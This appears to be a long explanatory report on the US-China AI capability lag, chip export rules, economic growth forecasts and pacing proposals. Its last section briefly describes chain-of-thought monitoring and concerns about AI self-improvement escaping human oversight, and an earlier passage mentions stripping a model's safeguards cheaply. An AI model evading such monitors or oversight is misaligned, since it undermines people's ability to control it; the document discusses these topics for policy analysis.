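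The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. A seven-month lag equalled 3.5 ECI points when the best score rose by 6 points a year, and it equals 8 points at the recent pace of 14 points a year. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly a comparison of China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The average lag is four months and the average gap is 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would correspond to a lag of about seven months, so Epoch AI's data support two different estimates of the lag.

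Estimates of national computing power are older and rougher. In an Epoch AI dataset of large AI clusters from early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total, and it assigned each cluster to the country where it stood, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's share. The ratio for private AI investment is larger. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1, alongside a performance gap of only 2.7%. But these investment figures leave out Chinese state funding, so they probably overstate the difference in resources.

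China is often ahead on price. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, suggests that leading Chinese models may cost a tenth as much to train, and TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper* has a similar figure in its headline. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found a much smaller difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability that didn't cost far more per token. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

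The result varies because DeepSeek charges more than OpenAI for new input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens) but much less for input the model has recently read ($0.0145 against $0.075). It also charges less for output ($3.48 against $4.50). An agent that rereads a million tokens, reads 20,000 new ones and writes 20,000 would cost 12 cents with DeepSeek and 18 cents with OpenAI. Summarising a new 100,000-token document in 2,000 tokens would cost 18 cents with DeepSeek and 8 cents with OpenAI.

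Competition alone can also narrow a price gap. Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% and 20% on two of its models in August, and that Anthropic dropped a planned price increase.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI's first evaluation, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the American models did better in nearly every category and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but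 still behind the leading American models.

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it eight months behind. Its method resembles the ECI's, but it uses individual tasks and weights five fields equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about three, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 13 times V4 Pro's. The last column below converts the percentages into odds.

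| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 4.1 |
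| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | – |

GPT-5.5 led by 33 to 39 percentage points on three benchmarks and by 7 or less on the other six. Two of those three use tasks that aren't public, so developers probably didn't train on them. CAISI built PortBench itself, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks came from the ARC Prize Foundation's restricted set. Some of the other gaps are small because the tests, such as those in mathematics, are too easy to separate good models. That can't explain the small gaps on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, where both models had plenty of room to improve.

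On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But CAISI weights fields equally, which gives the three tests with the widest gaps about half the weight in V4 Pro's score. Another reasonable weighting would produce a shorter lag.

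Moonshot's Kimi K3 received two opposite verdicts within a week in July 2026. In one, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. American policymakers had taken comfort in China lagging by six to twelve months, and Axios thought that gap might have disappeared.

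Six days after that article, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. The two institutes gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already break into small, badly defended networks. K3 could be close to the frontier at answering questions but far from it at hacking, so its lag can't be summarised as a single number of months.

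### The House report on open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their committees had been investigating since April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announcement. They collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Evidence from three companies can show why a business picks a Chinese model but not how many do, and the chairs acknowledge that much of the use is hard to track.

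The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Its main example is a model from Zhipu (Z.ai). In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release.

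The example does little to refute the six-month figure, since five months is close to six. It is more useful as evidence that a six-month lead may be too short to offer much protection, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and, by the committee's estimate, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

The chairs also attribute much of China's "apparent progress" to distillation, using outputs that fake accounts collected from American models. They say Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support. If so, the developers' low prices partly reflect subsidies rather than efficiency.

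*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' warning that removing these models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, as removing Huawei's network equipment did. The chairs recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American alternatives. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The case for these proposals is the same whether the lag is four months or eight. It depends more on price, because companies adopt cheap models that are good enough.

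### What the chip rules count

Export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The chip runs at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, so a manufacturer can't lower the TPP by quoting a different number format.

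The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* required a licence to send China data center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400. Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20, which matches the ratio of their TPPs. But the H20 can read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, close to the H200's 4,800. Memory speed often limits how fast a model generates text, so the H20 is fairly good for serving users even though it is poor for training.

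The Trump administration stopped H20 exports to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). In December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with the government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS would consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a chip to China also couldn't exceed half of those to American customers. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is far above it.

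The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and extends the controls to rented computing power. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will provide significant computing power to firms based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the customer is American.

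Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a total TPP above 12 million in one data center or a linked group, which is about 760 H200s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would take five months to reach 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The limit therefore restricts the training of good 2025 models, and frontier models even more. A Chinese company could still try to rent smaller amounts of compute from several unconnected data centers.

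The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 but never enforced. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security on the Diffusion Rule allocated total TPP to individual countries. These allocations would have written national shares of computing power directly into law, which the current rules don't do.

### The estimates behind the decisions

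Officials have cited China's small lag in model capability and its large lag in chip production to support different policies. In June 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said Chinese models were only three to six months behind American ones, and he favoured selling more American chips abroad. The same month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Supporters of export controls used numbers like Kessler's to argue that China couldn't make enough chips to replace the ones it was unable to buy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and 2% in 2027.

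When BIS justified the January 2026 rule, it referred only to the need to preserve American technological superiority and gave no estimate of Chinese computing power or model capability. Estimates of the gap were part of the public argument, but nothing in the rule tightens or loosens the controls when the gap changes. In the terms used earlier, the national lead supports a decision but does not trigger one the way a chip's TPP does.

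Licences also turned out to be a poor guide to deliveries. Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that he testified in July 2026 that very few had arrived. China was also restricting imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries came in August and that the US allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. With 100,000 H200s, a company could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

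The November rule followed a scandal at Nvidia rather than a new measurement. The headline of CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the two. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt raises doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement.

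### What a small capability gap can mean

A lag of a few months doesn't prove that export controls failed, though critics often treat it as proof. For most of the period, the controls had large holes. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Chinese firms could buy H20s for much of 2024 and 2025, and they rented better chips abroad, in arrangements whose legality BIS now questions. Judging the controls would require an estimate of how large the lag would have been without them.

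Distillation could also keep the gap small. A developer that copies American models should stay close behind them without overtaking them, which fits Epoch's finding that every leader has been American. Its models should also do worse on tasks where American companies block answers. K3's weak hacking results fit this, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, while a developer copying those models would have faced the safeguards. Zhipu's exploits fit less well, because Mythos Preview wasn't generally available and so would have been hard to copy. Zhipu may have developed much of that skill itself.

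The third possibility, which has the strongest evidence, is that benchmarks make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. Using CAISI's benchmarks instead of DeepSeek's added six months to one model's measured lag. Comparisons of released models also leave out the models that American companies haven't released, which would make the true lead longer.

### What a large compute gap is good for

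Matching one model takes little of a country's computing power. About 2,000 H100 chips could provide the training compute of Kimi K2 Thinking in two months. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about 120 times as much, yet it scored only 2 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That partly reflects large differences in efficiency between developers, and the Grok 4 estimate is speculative.

Serving customers takes much more compute than training. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so processing 42 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training K2 Thinking. A service that handles 10 trillion tokens a day would use that much in just over four days. Open weights let a Chinese developer avoid some of this computation, because customers run the model on their own chips, including American ones.

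Experiments also take a lot of compute. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. A rival with a tenth of that budget could afford one comparable run if it already knew what to train, but it would have nothing left for experiments. It could learn some of what it needs from the leader's published work and products, but it would need far more compute to take the lead.

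### The argument for controls, and against

Supporters of controls can point out that Chinese developers are seven or eight months behind with much less compute, so more chips might close the gap. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3× to 10×, effective compute grows 15× to 50×. A one-off tenfold increase in a developer's training compute would then be worth

log(10) / log(15) ≈ 10 months, or log(10) / log(50) ≈ 7 months

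of ordinary progress, about as much as the whole lag. This assumes that the developer could use the extra chips as well as the leaders do. It also assumes that chips, rather than access to American models, are what holds it back.

People who doubt that a lead of a few months justifies chip controls draw the opposite conclusion from the same lag. Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). James reports that domestic chips had already taken over much of that market when the H200s arrived, which suggests that restrictions help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. But Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, and China was pursuing chip independence anyway. The better objection is that chip controls do nothing about distillation or about models that anyone can already download. If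 the House chairs are right about how much Chinese developers copied, blocking fraudulent accounts might protect the lead at a lower cost.

How useful an eight-month lead is depends on its purpose. It may give software companies enough time to repair flaws that a new model can find, if they get early access to the model. It is much less useful for keeping a dangerous capability from others, because they will eventually get it anyway.

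The November rule could provide better evidence. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. If rented chips mattered, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, especially on private tests. But American companies may also block distillation more effectively or withhold more of their models over the same months, and a longer lag wouldn't show which change caused it.

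## How do economists turn AI progress measures into forecasts of growth?

Economists forecast AI's effect on growth in two main ways. Some estimate how much of the economy's work AI will help with and how much it will save on that work. Others put effective compute into a model of the whole economy, in which AI takes over more tasks as compute grows. The results range from less than 1% extra productivity over ten years to more than 20% growth in a single year. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much work AI will take over, and economists can't calculate that amount from a FLOP count or a capability score.

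### Tasks multiplied by savings

Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given quantity of labor and capital. If a technology makes some of the economy's work cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly that work's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage saving. Economists call this Hulten's theorem.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of American work, and assumed that about 23% of this would be worth automating within ten years. For the saving, he averaged two experiments. In one, customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour. In the other, people finished writing tasks in 40% less time. The average is 27%, and labor makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks:

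share of work = 0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 4.6%

cost saving = 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 14.4%

productivity gain = 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

That gain is spread over ten years, so it comes to less than 0.07% a year. GDP rises somewhat more, because businesses also invest more. A table in the US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) gives Acemoglu's range for GDP as 0.9–1.6%.

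This calculation doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Acemoglu used savings from early language models and kept them fixed for a decade. But a larger saving alone wouldn't change the answer much, since the gain would be only 2.5% even if AI did the labor in that 4.6% of work for free. The share of work matters more because it can rise much further than the saving can, but the evidence for it is weaker. The 23% used to calculate it comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the language models that most people now use at work.

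### Does a better model save more time?

Later experiments have mostly changed estimates of the saving. The one most relevant to AI progress measures, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), tested whether people work faster with models that took more compute to train. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing an experiment. Merali randomly assigned each of them one of 13 language models or no AI. A task took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15. Experienced professionals graded the results, and a grade of 5 or more out of 7 doubled the pay.

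People with any of the models earned 81% more base pay per minute than people without AI, equivalent to spending about 45% less time on each task. Their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Each year of model progress cut task time by a further 8%.

Merali attributes 56% of that yearly improvement to training compute and the rest to better algorithms. This split is much less certain than the 8%. Tasks took 6% less time with ten times the training compute, but a difference that large would appear by chance about three times in ten if compute had no effect. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reported an earlier trial in which ten times the compute made 300 translators 12.3% faster, so the size of the effect probably depends on the kind of work. Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's largest funder, paid for both trials.

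In the 2025 trial, people doing analysis and writing tasks scored about 4.3 out of 7 for quality whichever model they used. Merali also graded what the models produced by themselves. The best ones scored above 6, and each tenfold increase in compute added about half a point. So people improved the work of weak models and made the work of strong ones worse. If this is typical, a forecaster can't assume that rising capability scores will raise the quality of work that people do with AI. Companies would get the higher quality only by letting the model do the task alone, which is where the gap between tests and real work matters most.

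The trial also found much smaller gains on tasks that involved several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total pay by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on the others. Merali's participants used a plain text chatbot, so this result is weak evidence of how much the agents of late 2026 would help, since they can operate the tools themselves.

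### How 0.66% becomes 20%

Merali put these results into Acemoglu's formula and got a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. The calculation starts from the 81% gain and extends the 8% yearly cut in task time for five years, to represent the middle of the decade. Workers would then be 2.75 times as productive as they are without AI, a gain of 175%:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

Only part of the thirtyfold difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from better AI. Merali also dropped the assumption that just 23% of the exposed work would be worth automating, reasoning that running a model costs very little compared with professional wages. That change makes the result more than four times as large.

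Merali's second change is harder to defend. It multiplies by a productivity gain, where Acemoglu multiplies by a cost saving. The two are nearly equal when they are small, but a worker who becomes 2.75 times as productive has a productivity gain of 175% and saves only 64% of the labor cost. Labor is 57% of the cost of these tasks, so even free labor would save only 57%, yet Merali's figures imply a saving of almost 100%. The last two rows below use the 64% saving.

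| Version | Share of work | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Merali | 19.9% | 99.8% | 19.9% |
| Merali's time savings, as a cost saving | 19.9% | 36% | 7.2% |
| The same, with Acemoglu's share of work | 4.6% | 36% | 1.7% |

The formula holds each task's share of the economy fixed, so the true gain could be higher than 7.2% if people bought much more of whatever AI made cheap. But better evidence on time savings alone raises Acemoglu's estimate only from 0.66% to 1.7%. Any further increase has to come from the share of work AI affects, which these experiments didn't measure.

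### Old models in new trials

Trials published in 2026 also found large productivity gains. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reviewed them for the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026). He describes a trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which 137 law students did six realistic legal tasks. Some students used a system that looks up legal sources, and others used an early reasoning model. Productivity rose by 50–130% on five of the six tasks, and quality improved on at least four. The lookup system reduced invented citations, while the reasoning model improved the depth of the analysis.

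Publication takes so long that these results come from models well behind the frontier. The law students' trial, for example, came out in April 2026. Another trial that Rinehart presents as recent first appeared as a working paper in 2023. It found that consultants with AI worked 25% faster on suitable tasks but were 19% less likely to get the right answer on a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability.

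Not all the early results were positive. In the METR trial described above, the 16 programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they thought the tools had made them 20% faster. A forecaster who wants to estimate the effect of current models has to extrapolate from old ones, as Merali did, or rely on people's own reports, even though people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup, as the METR programmers did.

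### Effective compute in a growth model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes AI progress part of the forecast. In this model, society spends money on chips and research, effective compute grows, AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more chips. Effective compute (C) changes according to

change in C = C × s − C × d + I × H × S

where s is the growth rate of software efficiency, d is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete (about 30% a year), I is spending on new chips, H is the computing power a dollar buys, and S is software efficiency. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only with new purchases.

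The next equation turns compute into automation. Let E be the effective compute behind the best model, mostly its training compute plus an allowance for letting it run longer. Automation begins at a level E₁ and finishes at a level E₂. In between, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log E − log E₁) / (log E₂ − log E₁)

where f₀ is the share at the start. Suppose that f₀ is 10%, E₁ is 10²⁸ and E₂ is 10³⁶. These numbers are only for illustration. AI can then do 55% of tasks at 10³² and all of them at 10³⁶. If training compute grows 5× a year, getting from the first level to the last takes 6.8 years when efficiency improves 3× a year and 4.7 years when it improves 10×. Uncertainty about E₂ matters far more, since nobody has measured how much compute it takes to automate every job.

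Finally, output depends on capital (K) and on a combination of all the economy's tasks (W). With the default settings,

output = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where A is a constant. AI adds "digital workers" to the human workers on each task it can do. The tasks complement one another, so an unlimited supply of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The table shows how much output would rise if digital workers were unlimited on the automated tasks and capital stayed the same. It follows from the equations and the default settings.

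| Share of tasks automated | If displaced workers can't change tasks | If they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.05× | 1.08× |
| 50% | 2× | 3.1× |
| 90% | 10× | 45× |
| 99% | 100× | 2,000× |

Even with Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks automated, the gain is 5–8% instead of 0.66%, because automation provides unlimited labor for those tasks rather than a 27% saving. The largest gains are in the bottom rows. Tasks that still need people limit output, but once AI can do every task, an economy can create more workers by building more chips, and growth no longer depends on population.

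GATE's high growth therefore depends on the assumption that AI will eventually replace human labor in every task. Epoch AI concedes that this is unrealistic for software alone, since many jobs would also need robots. The assumption makes investment in AI look very valuable, because AI would replace labor for which the world pays about $50 trillion a year. Epoch AI reports that the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. In the default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found astonishing.

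The Council of Economic Advisers puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, about a hundredth of GATE's figure. The 23% is what a single planner would achieve by investing for everyone's benefit and knowing in advance that full automation was possible, not a forecast of what companies would do. Users can add uncertainty about automation or have the planner undervalue research, and either change reduces investment.

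GATE also leaves out shortages of training data, which makes its growth too fast, and technological progress outside AI, which makes it too slow. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called some of its cost assumptions controversial but valued the equations as "a starting point to argue about". GATE does seem useful for finding out which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but its default results shouldn't go into a budget forecast.

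### Can software research sustain itself?

AI could also raise growth by speeding up research, including research on AI. GATE's equation for software progress shows what this depends on:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ / S^φ

R is research effort, which GATE measures in dollars, and θ is a constant. A higher λ means extra effort speeds up progress more. A higher φ means each further improvement is harder to find. The ratio λ/φ is r, the returns to software research.

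Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the number of them that a fixed set of chips can run is proportional to software efficiency, S. R then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ − φ). If r is above 1, λ is larger than φ, so each doubling of S takes less time than the last even without new chips, whereas if r is below 1, each takes longer. For example, if λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months when r is 2, but 24 and 48 months when r is 0.5.

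Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI finds that published estimates of r are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1. Researchers get them by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. If both grew steadily, then

r = log(yearly growth in efficiency) / log(yearly growth in research effort)

If research effort tripled every year, an efficiency gain of 3× a year would give an r of 1. Gundlach's low figure of 1.6× would give 0.4, and Ho's best guess of 10× would give 2.1. So uncertainty about efficiency alone could put r well above or well below the threshold. Ho credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with pointing out that many estimates of r use the old 3× figure and so may be too low.

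Scale dependence brings r back down. If some efficiency gains appeared only because developers used more compute, those gains shouldn't be credited to research. The pretraining figures mentioned earlier were 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier, so on a logarithmic scale only 44% of the frontier gain would remain without the growth in compute. Multiplying the r of 2.1 by 44% gives about 0.9. This rough calculation shows that two reasonable corrections can nearly cancel out.

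Experiments are another bottleneck. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Ho said that many ideas look good in small runs but fail in large ones, so researchers need a lot of chips to find out what works. If research depends equally on researchers and on compute for experiments, and the two complement each other as strongly as tasks do in GATE, then an unlimited supply of AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would speed up research by at most 2.9×.

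Parallel work also has limits, because researchers duplicate one another's efforts and some steps must wait for earlier ones. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as much research effort makes progress only about 32 times as fast. Estimates of r include some of this effect, but they are based on a workforce that grew gradually. Nobody knows how much effort would be wasted if a company added a million AI researchers in a month.

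The strongest reply to these objections is that better data may need less compute than better algorithms. AI systems might make rapid progress by writing training material and practice problems, and they might also find ideas that people have missed. Ho still leans towards thinking compute will prevent an explosion, but he gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year, which would take five years even at his rate of 10× a year.

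Explosive progress in AI software wouldn't by itself produce 20% economic growth. Companies would still have to start using the models, and in GATE the tasks that AI couldn't do would still limit output.

### From faster tasks to more productive firms

Studies of whole firms find much smaller effects than trials of single tasks do. Rinehart describes Danish surveys from late 2023 and 2024 that covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations and were linked to employment records. AI chatbots saved an average of 2.8% of working time and had no measurable effect on pay or employment in any of the occupations.

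Central-bank research has produced both a very optimistic estimate and a fairly modest one. A 2024 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, forecast that AI would raise American GDP by 20–45% over ten years. A 2026 paper by some of the same authors, covering more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the US, found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4%. Small firms had no measurable gain, while firms that spent more on training their staff gained more. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is a ten-year forecast and the second measures early results, but growth would have to speed up a great deal to reach the forecast.

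The effect of the 4% gain on the whole economy depends on what counts as adoption. The Council of Economic Advisers cites three measures. About 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services in September 2025, 45% of businesses in another dataset paid for an AI subscription, and 78% of organisations in an international survey used AI in some way in 2024. If every adopter gained 4% and all firms were the same size, total productivity would rise by 0.4%, 1.8% or 3.1%, respectively.

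Central-bank staff also expect firms to need time to reorganise. A 2025 Federal Reserve staff paper compares AI to the electric motor, which raised productivity only after companies had redesigned their factories, and to the microscope, which helped people make discoveries. American factories began to electrify in the 1890s, but electricity didn't overtake steam until about 1920. In a trial at Slovakia's central bank, the workers who gained most from AI often weren't doing the tasks it suited best. The researchers calculated that moving people between tasks could raise output by more than 7%. These are staff studies rather than official forecasts, and none uses training compute or time horizons to predict growth.

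### What the White House inferred

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, does cite those measures. It argues in its January 2026 report that productivity statistics respond too late to serve as a warning, so the government should watch investment, performance and adoption. For investment, it cites training compute, which grows 4× a year, and spending on computing equipment and software, which grew at a 28% annual rate in the first half of 2025. For performance, it cites a coding benchmark on which the best score rose from 4% to 72% in a year, METR's seven-month doubling time and the falling prices measured by Epoch AI. For adoption, it cites AI companies' revenue and the 40% of workers who use generative AI in their jobs.

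The Council doesn't use any of these measures to calculate growth. Instead, it lists other people's forecasts and summarises them as an increase in GDP of between 1% and more than 45%. The top of that range mixes two different quantities. The Bank for International Settlements forecasts a total increase of 45% over ten years, while the economist Robin Hanson predicted in a 2001 paper that growth would be 45% every year if machines could do all human work. At that rate, an economy would be 41 times as large after ten years. The table below puts forecasts from the Council's list beside Merali's and GATE's.

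| Forecast | As published | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% of GDP in ten years | 0.1–0.2% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% of GDP in ten years | 0.7% |
| Merali | 20% of productivity in ten years | 1.8% |
| Bank for International Settlements paper, 2024 | 20–45% of GDP in ten years | 1.8–3.8% |
| GATE, default settings | World growth of 23% in 2027 | About 20% |
| Hanson, full automation | Growth of 45% a year | Over 40% |

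The report's only growth figure based on recent data is that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This figure measures money spent on building AI, whereas the lowest forecasts concern what AI will do for the economy over a decade, so it doesn't rule them out, although the Council says it seems to. Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. The Council says in a footnote that the figure comes before any productivity gains.

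The 1.3% may also overstate how much the spending itself added. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so if a company spends $10 billion on a data center and $7 billion of that buys foreign equipment, GDP rises by only $3 billion. The Council gives no calculation alongside the figure, so readers can't tell whether it allowed for imports.

Productivity statistics will be slow to show which forecast is right. A gain of less than 0.07% a year, as Acemoglu expects, would be too small to detect. An extra 1.8% a year, about what Merali forecasts, would roughly double normal American productivity growth and should be easy to see. But GATE and the comparison with electricity both allow for years of investment before most of the gains arrive.

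## Can a measure tell companies and governments when to slow down?

No measure that existed in December 2026 was enough on its own for companies and governments to decide when to slow down. Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, gives early warning, but it misses much of what makes a finished model capable, and a company could easily distort it. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research measure the danger more directly, but they are imprecise and the best evidence for them is secret.

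On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how far they develop their models. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supported the aim but disputed the measure. Both published figures that AI companies normally keep private.

### A number to stop at and a milestone to resume at

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. The central passage asks developers not to cross a limit until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone, after which the next limit would apply (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which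 a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of misbehavior.

Both companies worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must not allow this without human oversight, because nobody is yet sure how to keep such systems aligned with what people want.

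The proposal would use a number to decide when companies stop, but not when they resume. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If so, companies would either stop indefinitely or come under pressure to declare the milestone for resuming met on weak evidence. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the proposal doesn't name anyone to judge whether the milestone has been met. OpenAI employees replied to critics that the idea wasn't yet a specific proposal.

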